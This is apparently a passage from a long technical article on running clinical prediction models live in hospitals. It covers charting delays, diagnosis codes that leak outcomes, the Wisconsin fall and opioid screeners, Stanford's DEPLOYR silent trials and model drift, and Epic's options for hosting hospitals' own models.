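The model's output is a probability for every possible length, and a score for it has to take the whole range into account. Jiao and Kannampallil used the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS). Let *F*(*x*) be the model's probability that the anaesthetic lasts *x* minutes or less, and let *y* be its actual length. A perfect forecast would have *F* equal to 0 for every length below *y* and 1 from *y* upwards. The CRPS adds up the squared distance from that ideal over all lengths:

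CRPS = ∫ (*F*(*x*) − 1[*x* ≥ *y*])² d*x*

Here 1[*x* ≥ *y*] is 1 if *x* is at least *y* and 0 otherwise. CRPS is in minutes, and a perfect forecast scores 0. A schedule gives a single number, so its *F* jumps from 0 to 1 at that number and its CRPS is the size of its error. Suppose an operation booked for 120 minutes takes 150. The schedule scores 30, while a model that spread its probability evenly between 120 and 180 minutes scores 5. If the operation took 180 minutes, the schedule would score 60 and the model 20.

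Over ten months and 6.2 million predictions, the model's average score was 27.19 minutes (lower is better), compared with 51.66 for the schedule after the team corrected its usual bias. In every week of the test, the model's score was between 0.47 and 0.58 times the schedule's. A second model, trained on operations from May to July 2023, did only slightly better on the following months than the original (27.41 against 27.62), so the original had not become outdated.

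The comparison favours the model in two ways. The model uses the time elapsed, while the schedule does not change once the operation starts, so an operation booked for two hours and now in its fourth adds to the schedule's error every minute. Long operations also produce more predictions, so they weigh more in the average.

The CRPS also gives better scores to forecasts that accurately express their uncertainty, which a single number cannot do. If the schedule's errors followed a bell curve, replacing each scheduled time with an accurate range would lower the schedule's score by about 30%, to roughly 37 minutes. The model would still score better, but by less than the published figures suggest.

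### The delay before anyone types

The delay measured in St. Louis starts when an entry reaches the record. Heart rate and gas readings come automatically from the monitors and the anaesthesia machine, so three minutes is close to their total delay. Anaesthetists enter drugs and events by hand. If one injects a drug at 10:00 and types it in at 10:10, the model receives it at about 10:13, but the measured delay is three minutes.

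*Comparison of alphabetical versus categorical display format for medication order entry* (2012), from a hospital that was adopting Epic's anaesthesia software, explains why medication entries can be late. An anaesthetist may have to record dozens of doses within a few hours while doing more important work, and the doses cluster in the critical phases of the operation.

Late entries matter at the end of an operation, among other times. Jiao and Kannampallil believe the model gains most by recognising anaesthetics that are nearly over, from signs such as drugs that reverse muscle relaxants or prevent nausea. Anaesthetists type in these drugs, and the study did not measure how long they took to do so.

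Measuring charting delay requires an independent clock, because the record contains only the times that staff or machines entered. For *Man vs machine in emergency medicine*, Skyttberg, Chen and Koch (2018) placed a trained observer beside the nurses who assessed new arrivals at a Stockholm emergency department. The observer noted the time of 200 measurements of blood pressure, temperature, heart rate and oxygen saturation in 50 patients. Nurses charted the values as usual, while the measuring device also sent them straight to a copy of the record. The nurses' entries appeared an average of 7.7 minutes after the measurement, and the device's after 0.6 minutes. Of the 200 values, 10 were missing from the nurses' entries and 4 from the device's.

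A delay of nearly eight minutes is probably close to the shortest that hand charting can achieve, because the patients had just arrived, the values were needed at once, and somebody was watching. Even so, nurses there said that assistants could take measurements but not enter them, so the assistants wrote the values on paper and handed them to a nurse.

On ordinary wards the wait can be much longer. *Improving Accuracy and Timeliness of Nursing Documentation of Pediatric Early Warning Scores* (Dean, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) describes a children's hospital where nurses combined vital signs and their own examination into a score, and had to call an emergency team if it was 5 or more. In a typical month, the score appeared a median of 54 minutes after the recorded time of the vital signs. Nurses had been working out the score in their heads and entering it later. In September 2015 the hospital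 changed the form so that nurses entered the components and the EHR added them up, and the median fell to 20 minutes.

The nurses charted sicker children faster. Before the change, the median delay was 41 minutes for scores of 5 or more and 82 minutes for scores of 2 or less. All the children in the sample had needed the emergency team or an unplanned move to intensive care, so the figures may not hold for stable patients. With this pattern, correcting a training set by delaying every reading by 54 minutes would make the sickest patients' readings available too late and the others too early, so part of the temporal leak would remain.

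The three minutes in St. Louis are small compared with these figures. On a ward with a 54-minute charting delay, a better form saved half an hour, whereas a faster pipeline could save a minute or two.

Recorded times can be wrong. In *Manifestations and Potential Consequences of Information Distortion in Electronic Nursing Records* (2026), a nurse describes ticking off at noon all the patient-education items that had come up since seven in the morning. Another describes giving extra insulin before the doctor had changed the order, though the time in the record afterwards "looks perfect". Albu and colleagues give the example of a nurse who finishes a task at 09:12 and records it at 11:31, while the software fills in the planned time of 08:00. A researcher who sees only the 08:00 cannot recover the other two times.

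### Falls after an emergency visit

Of the patients who came to the University of Wisconsin's emergency department after a fall, 34% had already been there in the previous six months. They could have been referred then to a clinic that helps prevent falls. *Operationalizing a real-time scoring model to predict fall risk among older adults* (Engstrom, Adelaine and colleagues, 2022) describes how the hospital turned a research model into an alert to prompt such referrals. The model estimates whether a patient aged 65 or over will fall within 180 days of the visit.

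In the first stage, the team used a research dataset of 9,687 visits with about 725 features. Of the six models they chose, a logistic regression had the lowest AUROC, 0.72, and random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees, had the highest, 0.78.

Some of the features were diagnosis codes for the visit itself. Professional coders added most of these after the visit, often several days later, although the researchers had thought that the doctor entered them during it. Most of the codes therefore did not exist at discharge, when a doctor could make the referral. The team replaced them with the chief complaint, the reason the patient gives for coming in.

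In this case the codes arrived late but did not leak the outcome. They described the visit, not the fall months afterwards, so the research model's accuracy was real for any use that could wait a week, such as a clinic phoning patients at home. But the hospital wanted an alert in the emergency department, before the codes were available.

The team also cut the 725 features to 15, because someone would have to find each one in the live database and keep checking that its meaning hadn't changed. They kept age, height, weight, dementia, help with walking and earlier falls at home. They dropped vital signs, laboratory values and old diagnoses, which added too little to justify maintaining them.

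In the second stage, the team wrote new queries for the hospital's reporting database, one feature at a time, and a logistic regression scored an AUROC of 0.69 with data from these queries. In the third stage, the software took the same features from the transactional database, sent them to a model in the cloud and returned a score to the EHR. The project took 15 months from the first talks with the hospital's operational staff to live use.

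The AUROC fell from 0.78 to 0.69 for several reasons. The hospital's IT staff wanted a regression because this was their first model of the kind, and switching from the forest to a regression lowered the AUROC by 0.06 on the research data. The missing codes, the shorter list of features and the new queries together account for the other 0.03. Engstrom and colleagues thought the drop was acceptable for a model that was easier to run and explain. They give no AUROC for the live scores, so the drop in use may have been larger.

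The team would have preferred to show the alert earlier in the visit, but the data needed to judge eligibility were complete only at discharge. The alert therefore interrupts the doctor in a part of the chart that doctors must go through for every discharge. The team based the alert's threshold on how many referrals the clinic could take each week. *Effectiveness of an Emergency Department–Based Machine Learning Clinical Decision Support Tool* (2023) is the protocol for a study of whether the alerts prevent falls.

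### Codes that contain the answer

Diagnosis codes are a bigger problem when a model predicts something within the same hospital stay. In *Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage*, Ramadan, Liu and colleagues (2025) reviewed the literature and found such codes in many published models. To test how much the codes reveal about the outcome, they trained models on 422,534 admissions from the MIMIC-IV database to predict death in hospital from the stay's diagnosis codes alone, without vital signs, laboratory results or drugs. The AUROC was about 0.97 for all three types of model, higher than published models had reached on the same data with far more information.

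The codes that raised the predicted risk most included cardiac arrest, brain death and palliative care. Doctors don't have these codes on the first day. Albu and colleagues suggest inspecting the features that a trial model relies on most. Seeing brain death among them would immediately reveal that the model uses information recorded too late.

Other leaks come from inputs that seem harmless. One of the models gave considerable weight to a code for a superficial injury to the cornea. Ramadan and colleagues suspect that staff record such minor problems mainly for patients who are doing well, which would make the code a sign that the patient would probably live.

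Hospital bills in the United States also mark whether each condition was present on admission, but this mark does not make the codes available any earlier, because coders add it after they assign the code.

### Reading notes for signs of opioid misuse

Many hospitals do not routinely ask new inpatients about opioid misuse, but doctors and nurses often mention it in their notes. Afshar, Adelaine and colleagues, in *Deployment of Real-time Natural Language Processing and Deep Learning Clinical Decision Support* (2023), describe a screener at the University of Wisconsin's hospital that reads the notes and suggests a visit from the hospital's addiction specialists. A note passes through these steps:

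1. A clinician files the note in Epic. An interface program called Cloverleaf sends it as an HL7 message to a machine in Microsoft's cloud, which stores it and confirms receipt.
2. Every 15 minutes, a script collects new notes and passes them to cTAKES, a free program that finds medical terms and replaces each with a standard code. "Heroin misuse" gets one code and "history of heroin misuse" another.
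3. A neural network takes the codes from all the notes since the patient arrived, up to 24 hours' worth, and returns a probability of opioid misuse, which the software saves in a table.
4. When a clinician opens the patient's chart, Epic's own cloud service asks for the saved score.
5. If the score is 0.05 or more, an alert in the chart recommends the specialists and offers to order the consultation.

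The team aimed to process 1,000 notes a minute and limit downtime to less than nine hours a year. In silent testing, an alert could appear within minutes of a note. A note may wait up to 15 minutes for the next run of the script, and the alert then appears only when somebody opens the chart.

The codes remove most of the private detail from the text and make the model easier to share, but they also simplify the text. The team did not use cTAKES's negation detection, so "denies heroin misuse" could produce the same code as "heroin misuse".

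Before launch, a doctor and an informatics specialist reviewed 100 hospital stays from 2021 to test the screener. It caught 93% of the patients with opioid misuse and correctly cleared 92% of the others. The confidence interval for the 93% is 66% to 99%, which implies that only about 14 patients had misuse. The review tested the model's classifications and gives little evidence about whether the notes would arrive in time.

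The project's longest delay was over security. Patient data had to pass between Microsoft's cloud and Epic's, and it took an extra six months to set up monitoring and checks that satisfied the hospital.

The team trained the model on complete sets of notes from the first 24 hours, but in use it scores whatever notes have arrived, which may be only one three hours into a stay. When the alerts came late, the team added notes from the emergency department, which could help. For example, one man came in with abdominal pain, and the nurse's arrival note listed an old heroin overdose in his medical history. The model gave that note alone a score of 0.68.

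### What the alerts changed

Afshar, Resnik and colleagues (2024), in *Outcomes and Cost-Effectiveness of an EHR-Embedded AI Screener for Identifying Hospitalized Adults*, compared hospital stays from March to October 2023, when the screener was in use, with stays from the same months of 2021 and 2022, for a total of 51,760 stays. Addiction specialists saw 1.35% of patients before the screener was introduced and 1.51% while it was in use.

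The study tested only whether consultations had become less frequent by more than half a percentage point, and they had not. This test was easy to pass because the rate could have dropped by more than a third without failing it, and because doctors could still request consultations on their own.

The alerts appeared in 157 stays, or about 9 in every 1,000, whereas the earlier validation had led the team to expect 26 in every 1,000. Clinicians saw 4,328 alerts in those stays and dismissed 3,789 without giving a reason. Thirty-four patients got a consultation through the alert. Among patients who had a consultation ordered in the first three days, the median wait from admission rose from 8.4 to 11.7 hours.

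Before the screener, 13.7% of the patients whom the specialists saw returned to hospital within 30 days, compared with 7.9% with it. Afshar and colleagues estimate that this drop amounts to 15.6 avoided readmissions. But only 34 of the 267 consultations in the screener period came through the alert. At the old rate, about five of those 34 patients would have returned, so preventing all of those readmissions would account for less than a third of the estimate. Afshar and colleagues suggest that repeated alerts may also have reminded doctors of the service. Other differences between the years are at least as likely an explanation, and readmissions among all inpatients did not change.

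The University of Wisconsin School of Medicine and Public Health's *AI screening tool helps refer patients for opioid use disorder treatment* reports 47% lower odds of readmission for patients the AI identified than for patients whose doctors requested the consultation. The trial can't support that claim because it compared everyone the specialists saw in one period with everyone they saw in another.

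The costs are better established. Building the screener took 28 months and cost $355,700, including $234,300 for staff. Running it for eight months cost $106,100. The *Nature Medicine* version of *Clinical implementation of AI-based screening for risk for opioid use disorder*, published in 2025, reports that $101,400 of the running cost paid for a machine learning engineer's work over those eight months and $2,800 for storage and computing. Afshar and colleagues calculate a cost of $6,801 for each readmission avoided, against about $16,300 for a typical readmission. If the alert had avoided only the five or so readmissions that it could have prevented directly, the cost per readmission avoided would have been more than $20,000.

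### How soon a model can rely on each kind of data

The table ranks five kinds of data by how soon a live model can use them with confidence. The ranking depends on both how quickly a value becomes available and whether people can tell later when it did.

| Data | Wait before a model can read it | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor readings | Under a minute to reach the record in Stockholm; about three more to reach the model in St. Louis | A loose sensor sends a false value |
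| Laboratory results | The time the test takes, which can exceed a day for bacterial cultures | A preliminary result changes |
| Charted vital signs | About 8 minutes in Stockholm; close to an hour for scores on the children's wards | The charted time is an estimate or a default |
| Notes | Until the author files the note, then up to 15 minutes in Madison | The note is incomplete or repeats old history |
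| Diagnosis codes | Days after the visit | The coder already knows the outcome |

Monitor readings arrive first because no one has to type them, and no one checks them unless the hospital asks nurses to approve each value. One of the Stockholm nurses pointed out that oxygen saturation can read falsely low in a patient with cold hands, and Albu and colleagues mention bladder thermometers that slip out and measure room temperature. A model that uses the raw feed needs rules for such values, and those rules must work in real time, without the later readings that would expose the error.

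I would rank a laboratory result above a blood pressure that a nurse types in as a model input, even though the laboratory result may well take longer to arrive. The laboratory's software records when the result appeared, so a researcher can rebuild exactly what was known at any hour. Results go through several versions before a specialist signs off the last, but the value rarely changes, and the updates usually come within minutes or hours.

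Charted vital signs depend on how busy the nurse is and how ill the patient looks. *Development and Comparative Performance of Physiologic Monitoring Strategies in the Emergency Department* (2022) reports that how often they are measured varies with the ward, the staffing and the patient's condition. Typed drug doses belong in the same row of the table, as the anaesthetists' entries show.

Notes have an advantage over vital signs because one sentence can sum up years of history, but clinicians may write them hours after seeing the patient. A model that uses notes should train on only those already written at the hours when it will run.

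Diagnosis codes from the current stay arrive last, and no data pipeline can deliver them sooner. Codes from earlier stays are usually safe to use, although Ramadan and colleagues warn that disputes with insurers can change them long after the stay. For the current stay, they suggest taking diagnoses from the problem list that doctors keep during treatment, if the hospital stores the time of each entry.

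## Stanford's DEPLOYR, which connects a hospital's own models to the record

At Stanford, Corbin and colleagues built DEPLOYR to connect many models to the record, whereas the teams in St. Louis and Madison each connected one. Researchers use one piece of its software to train and test a model on past records, the hospital uses another to run the model on current patients, and a dashboard tracks how well the predictions match what happened.

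### Why Stanford built its own connection

Epic sells a platform, then called Nebula, for hosting hospitals' own models. Corbin and colleagues grant that such platforms reduce maintenance and make it easier for hospitals with the same EHR to share a model, but they object that models researchers train on their own hospital's data warehouse remain difficult to run there. *Real time machine learning prediction of next generation sequencing test results*, a later Stanford study that uses DEPLOYR, adds that outsourcing can be expensive and doesn't allow enough customization for each model's needs.

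Other hospitals had written their own software and fed it data from Clarity, which refreshes nightly. That was too slow for Stanford, which wanted to predict the result of a blood test when a doctor ordered it. The best predictor of a patient's next hemoglobin result is usually the last one, which may be only hours old and not yet in Clarity.

So DEPLOYR reads Chronicles through the interfaces that Epic opens to outside software. Stanford received credentials for them by registering DEPLOYR in Epic's marketplace, App Orchard. Stanford still trains the models on its research repository, which then held de-identified records of more than 2.4 million patients from 2009 to 2021. The researchers needed approval from the university's ethics board to train on the repository, while the live connection counts as hospital operations and may be used only for quality improvement.

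Training a model on one database and running it on another risks the infrastructure shift that Ötles and colleagues measured at Michigan. Corbin and colleagues accepted that risk to get current data, and gave DEPLOYR a silent mode so that a team can check for any drop in performance before clinicians see the model's scores.

Stanford kept using vendor models in the meantime. The Hospitalist summarises a study of Epic's deterioration score at Stanford's hospital, where the software calculated the score every 15 minutes in 2021 and 2022.

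### One prediction, from click to outcome

When a doctor signs an order for a complete blood count, a common test that includes hemoglobin, white cells and platelets, it triggers a Best Practice Advisory, Epic's name for its alerts. An alert normally displays a message on the screen, but a hospital can also have it run in the background and send a web request. Stanford's alert sends the patient's identifier to the hemoglobin model's web address.

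That address points to an Azure Function, a small program that Microsoft's cloud starts when a request comes in, so the hospital doesn't keep a server of its own running between orders. The function runs in the hospital's section of the cloud, and Corbin and colleagues report that the data never leave the hospital's internal network.

At this point the function has only the patient's identity, so it requests the patient's demographics, problem-list diagnoses, medication orders and earlier laboratory results from Chronicles, using FHIR for some requests and Epic's own interfaces for others. It then converts the responses into the format used in training. For these models, the inputs are mostly counts, such as the number of orders the patient has had for a particular drug.

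This step maps between the two databases. If the research repository and Chronicles identify the same drug differently, the function has to match both identifiers. Otherwise the count is zero, and the model scores the patient as if they had never taken the drug.

The model then computes the probability that the hemoglobin will fall outside the laboratory's normal range, and the function returns it to Epic in reply to the alert's request. In live use, Epic could interrupt the order and suggest skipping the test. In a silent trial, it shows nothing. For models whose predictions don't require an interruption, the function can write the score to a column in the patient list, where doctors can hover over it to see its recent trend and the features that contributed most.

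The function also saves a package containing the patient's identifier, the time, the features and the score. Later, a scheduled program that the team calls a label extractor looks up the outcome and adds it to the package. Every model needs its own extractor. The one for hemoglobin can finish as soon as the laboratory reports the result, while one for readmission has to wait 30 days.

Once the outcome is attached, the dashboard can update the model's AUROC and calibration, both overall and for groups such as women or Black patients. It also charts the distribution of each feature over time, so a drug count that suddenly drops to zero would be visible. The packages also give researchers an unchanging copy of the live model's input data.

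### Clicks and timers

A click is the better trigger when a prediction informs one decision. The click identifies the patient and comes at the moment of the decision, and the software gathers features for that patient alone. But the doctor may be waiting for the answer. Corbin and colleagues warn that a more complex model adds to the wait, and they advise checking whether it is accurate enough to justify the delay.

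Models of patient deterioration or sepsis usually run on a timer, because no single click marks when either begins. At each run, the function retrieves the list of patients on a ward from Epic and gathers features for each of them. On a ward of 30 patients, ten requests per patient every 15 minutes would total 28,800 requests a day. If doctors on the same ward placed 30 blood count orders a day, a model with the same features that ran on each order would make 300.

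Some models that run on a timer don't need to run often. At Amsterdam UMC, a model described in *Cardiology hospital admission risk prediction* runs once each morning, in silent mode, on every cardiology outpatient due that day. It estimates the risk of an unplanned hospital stay or death within two years, and it runs on a computing cluster between the data warehouse and Epic. The appointment list exists before the day begins, and using a day-old blood pressure hardly changes a two-year forecast. Stanford's direct connection to Chronicles would add work but little accuracy for a model like this.

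An alert triggered by a click can also reach the wrong person. In the Stanford study of genetic tests, the team wanted to compare the model's estimate with that of the blood specialist treating the patient, but a nurse or another member of staff usually placed the order and would have seen the question instead. The team used a silent alert to detect each order and emailed the specialists a list every week or two. This worked only because the test results take about three weeks to come back.

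The opioid screener in Madison used both triggers. A timer ran the model, and a click fetched the saved score. The doctor didn't have to wait for the model, but the score was as old as the last run.

### Twelve laboratory models in silence

From January 11 to February 15, 2023, Stanford ran 12 models silently on live orders. Four predicted components of the complete blood count, seven predicted components of the metabolic panel (a group of blood chemistry tests), and one predicted magnesium. Each was a random forest that ran when a doctor signed the order and estimated whether the result would be abnormal. The models were meant to find tests doctors could skip because the result was already fairly certain.

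For each kind of test, the team drew 14,000 past orders from the research repository, 2,000 from each year from 2015 to 2021. The live trial included 18,982 patients with blood counts, 16,441 with metabolic panels and 5,234 with magnesium tests.

| Result predicted | AUROC on past data | AUROC live | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sodium | 0.79 | 0.71 | −0.08 |
| White blood cells | 0.76 | 0.69 | −0.07 |
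| Carbon dioxide | 0.69 | 0.62 | −0.07 |
| Potassium | 0.67 | 0.60 | −0.07 |
| Hemoglobin | 0.88 | 0.83 | −0.05 |
| Blood urea nitrogen | 0.85 | 0.80 | −0.05 |
| Magnesium | 0.70 | 0.65 | −0.05 |
| Hematocrit | 0.86 | 0.83 | −0.03 |
| Albumin | 0.88 | 0.85 | −0.03 |
| Creatinine | 0.78 | 0.75 | −0.03 |
| Platelets | 0.79 | 0.77 | −0.02 |
| Calcium | 0.80 | 0.79 | −0.01 |

Every model did worse live, by an average of nearly 0.05. For six of them (sodium, white cells, carbon dioxide, hemoglobin, urea nitrogen and hematocrit), the 95% confidence intervals of the two figures do not overlap. The 12 results are not independent, because the models share a pipeline and many of the same patients, and hematocrit and hemoglobin measure almost the same thing. Still, chance alone is unlikely to explain the consistent drop.

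Corbin and colleagues suggest three causes. Patients and care may have changed since the past orders, some data that looked available in the repository may not have been available when the live model ran, and the mapping between the two databases may have been imperfect. The trial cannot show how much each contributed, because the past and live orders differ in both their years and their data path, and the team, unlike the Michigan team, did not extract the live orders again from the repository.

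The models were more accurate for patients with more features available, and the number available differed between the past and live data, which suggests that the data path contributed to the fall in AUROC. The patients differed too. Those with magnesium orders had an average age of 53 in the past data and 62 in the live trial, too large a gap to have come from changes in the hospital's patients over so short a time. One possible reason is that the research repository also holds records from Stanford's children's hospital, while the alerts ran in the record system of its sister organisation, Stanford Health Care. If so, part of the fall in AUROC would come from a mismatch between the training patients and those who set off the alert, rather than from the passage of time or the data mapping.

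A loss of this size can determine whether a model is worth using. The potassium model was weak on past data, and its live score of 0.60 was not far above chance. The hemoglobin model lost 0.05 but was still good. Corbin and colleagues recommend basing the final decision to launch on the live figures. They also suggest setting a minimum number of available features, below which the software gives no prediction.

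### When a useful alert spoils its own statistics

Monitoring a model gets harder once clinicians can see its scores. If an alert leads a doctor to cancel a test, there is no result to check the prediction against.

Suppose a model predicts normal results for 600 orders and is right about 540 of them, or 90%. The alerts lead doctors to cancel 300 of these tests, all of which would have come back normal. Of the 300 tests that go ahead, 240 are normal, so the dashboard shows 80% accuracy. The model has not changed, but the record no longer includes the easiest cases. Retraining the model on the remaining results would therefore use a distorted sample, and Corbin and colleagues warn that such updates can do more harm than good.

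DEPLOYR can therefore withhold alerts at random. If it hid a tenth of the 600, those 60 tests would go ahead as usual, about 54 would be normal, and the team would recover the true figure of 90%. Withholding alerts at random also allows a fair comparison between patients whose doctors saw the alert and patients whose doctors didn't.

Stanford has since run such a comparison. In *SmartAlert*, Liang, Amrollahi and colleagues (2025) tested an alert meant to discourage repeat blood counts. Their randomised pilot covered 9,270 admissions to eight units at two hospitals from August 2024 to March 2025. Corbin and Jonathan Chen, who both helped develop DEPLOYR, took part. In the 52 hours after an alert, patients had an average of 1.54 blood counts, compared with 1.82 in the comparison group, a 15% reduction. The safety measures did not worsen.

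SmartAlert predicts whether a test result will be stable, which is more useful for patients in the hospital than predicting whether it will be abnormal, as the 12 earlier models did. If a patient's hemoglobin has been low and steady for a week, tomorrow's result will be abnormal too, but the doctor already knows that. One of the project's lessons, according to Liang and colleagues, is to agree with clinicians on what the model may and may not do. A silent trial can't produce that agreement because clinicians don't receive the alerts.

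### A genetic test, an Epic update and a longer list of genes

The 2025 study of genetic tests applied the same design to a harder question. Stanford's Heme-STAMP test looks for mutations in more than 200 genes linked to blood and lymphatic cancers. It is expensive, and doctors disagree about who needs it. The team trained a random forest on 3,472 orders placed between May 2018 and September 2021 to estimate whether the test would find at least one disease-causing mutation. From June 2022 to March 2023, a silent alert triggered the model whenever the test was ordered for a patient of one of three participating specialists.

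The live AUROC was 0.77, compared with 0.76 on past data. The specialists who had ordered the tests scored 0.78 with their own estimates, and another specialist, working from the charts, scored 0.72. The model did not use the clinic notes, pathology reports or imaging results that the doctors could read.

During the study, an Epic update changed the names of some medications. An update like this is dangerous for a model that relies on hand-written mappings, because it can make the model's inputs wrong without causing an error. The request to Chronicles still returns the drug, but if the mapping looks for the old name, the feature records that the patient isn't taking it. Allopurinol, which doctors give to prevent a complication of blood cancer treatment, was among the model's most influential features. If an update had renamed it and nobody had corrected the mapping, the model would have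 underestimated the risk of many patients already in treatment.

The laboratory also added genes to the test during the study. Because a harmful mutation in any one of the genes makes the result positive, the added genes made a positive result more likely. Repairing every mapping would still leave a model trained to predict the results of the older test.

The model appeared to keep its accuracy through both changes, but the trial was small. The team had planned for 100 cases, enough to distinguish an AUROC of 0.80 from one of 0.60 but not to detect a loss of a few points. Like the trial of the 12 models, this one cannot separate the effect of the change of year from that of the change of data path. One plausible reason the accuracy held is that an update to medication names does not affect the model's other main inputs, which included age, earlier blood diseases and parts of the blood count.

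The team reviewed cases where the model and the doctors disagreed sharply, and found that some of the disagreements came from missing data. The specialists could read earlier mutation reports in free text or in other hospitals' records, but the model could not. Other disagreements came from the doctors' overconfidence about a diagnosis. Averaging the model's estimate with the ordering doctor's gave a Brier score of 0.21, against 0.36 for the doctor alone, although the confidence intervals overlap. Showing doctors the model's estimate had little effect. They changed their own estimate in a fifth of the disputed cases, and never enough to cross 50%.

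### Four systems that nobody changed

One Stanford trial lasted five weeks and the other nine months. In *Validation is not enough*, Kopanitsa (2026) followed four unnamed systems at a large healthcare organisation for 18 to 24 months of routine use. In that time nobody retrained the models, changed their features or moved their alert thresholds, so the study shows what happens to models that are not maintained.

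Besides AUROC, Kopanitsa tracked the calibration slope. A researcher obtains it by fitting a line between the model's scores and the outcomes, both expressed as log-odds, where the log-odds of a probability *p* is ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)):

log-odds of the outcome = *a* + *b* × log-odds of the score

If the scores match reality, the intercept *a* is 0 and the slope *b* is 1. A slope below 1 means the scores are too extreme, with high ones too high and low ones too low.

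| System | AUROC before launch | First six months | Later | Slope before launch | First six months | Later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: deterioration on hospital wards | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.78 | 1.01 | 0.88 | 0.71 |
| B: sepsis | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.99 | 0.86 | 0.69 |
| C: diagnosis in specialist clinics | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 1.02 | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| D: 30-day risk from CT and MR scans | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.79 | 1.03 | 0.95 | 0.89 |

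The deterioration model's calibration worsened before its discrimination did. In the first six months, its AUROC fell by only 0.01, which a team tracking that figure alone would probably have ignored, but its calibration slope fell from 1.01 to 0.88. In later months, the slope was 0.71 and the intercept was −0.36. If Kopanitsa estimated the two together, as is common, a patient with a score of 80% had an actual risk of about 65%, and one with a score of 5% had an actual risk of about 8%. A ward that calls for help at a fixed score would therefore be calling for a different group of patients than it had planned.

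Kopanitsa then looked for measures associated with calibration. The proportion of missing inputs had the closest association with a falling slope in systems A and B. Data latency was also associated with calibration in three of the four systems, and changes in which features were available had the closest association in the scan-based system. Changes in patient demographics had almost no association with calibration in any system. When Kopanitsa left out each system in turn, the operational measures always explained at least 21% of the variation in calibration, and the population measures at most 7%.

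The missing values in systems A and B were mostly recent vital signs, laboratory results still pending when the model ran, and forms that staff had not yet completed. The same inputs arrived late in Stockholm, London and St. Louis. Live data can be good when a hospital launches a model and become less complete later, because a new form or routine changes when staff enter information.

This is evidence of association, and Kopanitsa presents it as such. Missing data grew over the months while calibration worsened, and two measures that drift in opposite directions will be correlated whatever the cause. The explanation is more credible because the pooled analysis includes a term for time, which removes a steady trend, and because changes in missingness and latency tended to come before the loss of accuracy.

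Staff responses to the predictions are harder to rule out as a cause of the falling slopes. System A gives the ward team a list of patients to review, and System B sends real-time alerts. If a warning leads to treatment that prevents a transfer to intensive care, the high score looks wrong afterwards, and the slope falls even though the model worked. Systems C and D do not interrupt anyone, and their slopes fell less. But A and B also depend most on fresh vital signs and laboratory results, so late data would produce the same pattern. Kopanitsa acknowledges that alerts can affect outcomes, but the study cannot measure that effect without randomly withholding alerts. Staff responses also do not fit the result for the scan-based system, which interrupted nobody yet had the largest fall in AUROC, 0.07.

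The practical case for monitoring a model's inputs is stronger than the causal one. A hospital can count missing inputs as soon as the model runs, but it has to wait 3 to 14 days to learn whether a sepsis warning was right and 2 to 8 weeks for a confirmed diagnosis. DEPLOYR's saved packages already contain the data needed to count missing inputs.

### The people behind the connection

The cloud computing and storage for Stanford's five-week trial cost less than $300. Assuming each patient had only one order for each kind of test, the 12 models made about 196,000 predictions, which cost less than a sixth of a cent each. Staff cost far more, and at Madison the machine learning engineer accounted for almost all of the opioid screener's running costs.

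Stanford Health Care's IT department formed a data science team for DEPLOYR. Corbin and colleagues describe the skills a hospital needs to run such a system:

- Engineers connect the data and manage the cloud programs.
- Data scientists build, monitor and evaluate the models.
- Specialists in the EHR set up the alerts and repair the connections after an upgrade.
- Network and security staff control how patient data travel between the record and the cloud.

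The EHR specialists' work is ongoing because the hospital must install its vendor's updates whether or not they suit the models, and after each one somebody has to check that every feature still has the same meaning. The work grows with the number of features, which is why the Madison falls team kept only 15. Moving a model to a hospital with another vendor would also require much of this work. DEPLOYR's FHIR requests should carry over, but engineers there would need to rebuild the alerts, the requests that use Epic's own interfaces and the mappings from that hospital's warehouse.

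Poddar and colleagues advise deciding early which team will be responsible for keeping a model running once the researchers have moved on. They call this team the model's operational home. Their own software also logged the counts and averages of important features at each run, an easy way to notice that a drug has disappeared from the data. For a hospital's first model, they recommend building a connection for that model alone, because a general platform takes more time, experience and careful design. On that view, DEPLOYR is worthwhile only from the second or third model onwards.

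Stanford has since formalised this upkeep in a framework that its hospitals now use. Keyes, Callahan and colleagues (2025) describe it in *Monitoring Deployed AI Systems in Health Care*. Each system has a plan that specifies which measures to watch, when to review them, who must act if they change and what that person should do. One part of the framework covers the surrounding IT, including changes elsewhere, such as a renamed medication, that have unintended effects on a model. Keyes and colleagues say that the effort and cost may be too much for health systems with limited resources. The Institute for Healthcare Improvement (IHI) reports that some organisations share responsibility for each model among a clinician, a data scientist and an IT specialist, but that most lack the staff or funding to monitor models comprehensively.

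A hospital that can afford the staff can run any type of model, choose the trigger, keep a complete set of the inputs and randomise its alerts without asking a vendor. Slides from UCSF (2024) show a similar platform, with a feature store that takes historical data from Clarity and real-time data from Chronicles. Researchers can draw both from one place, though engineers still have to make the two sources agree. Stanford now also has ChatEHR, which connects AI models to real-time clinical data inside Epic, according to Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI.

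Some models don't need an automatic connection to the record. *Implementation of machine learning in the clinic* describes a trial at Duke in which a script scored radiotherapy patients using data from the hospital's data warehouse. The researchers then entered alerts for high-risk patients by hand in the cancer department's record system and emailed the treating teams. The whole process took the lead investigator a median of an hour and a half each week. A course of radiotherapy often lasts several weeks, so an alert that arrives a day late is still useful.

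## Epic's hosting platform for hospitals' own models and its use at Michigan in 2020

A hospital without the staff to run something like Stanford's DEPLOYR can buy most of the connection between model and record from Epic. Epic's Cognitive Computing Platform takes data from the record, runs a model on them and files the score where clinicians can see it. In 2020 KLAS Research, a firm that surveys hospitals about their software, reported that most of Epic's AI customers used Epic's library of ready-made models. A hospital needs a licence for the Cognitive Computing Developer Platform to run its own model. The licence also lets it adjust Epic's models to local patients and bring in data from outside Epic.

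### Two ways to load a model

The older and simpler way to load a model into Epic uses Predictive Model Markup Language (PMML), a standard text format for describing models. For a logistic regression, the file lists the inputs, the weight of each and the constant to add. The hospital imports the file into its operational database, and Epic's software rebuilds the formula from it. An analyst (a member of the hospital's IT staff who configures Epic) then matches each input to an item in the record. Epic limits the file to 4 MB and accepts only naive Bayes models (which combine a separate probability for each feature), decision trees, forests of such trees and certain regressions, so a neural network cannot be imported this way.

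The other way is Nebula, Epic's managed cloud, which runs on Microsoft's Azure. The hospital uploads a working Python program instead of a description of the model. Epic recommends Nebula over PMML and allows any Python modelling package, including PyTorch, a common tool for neural networks. The program can include extra code and data files and call outside services that the hospital's IT department has approved. Madison's opioid screener relied on such a call to fetch its saved score.

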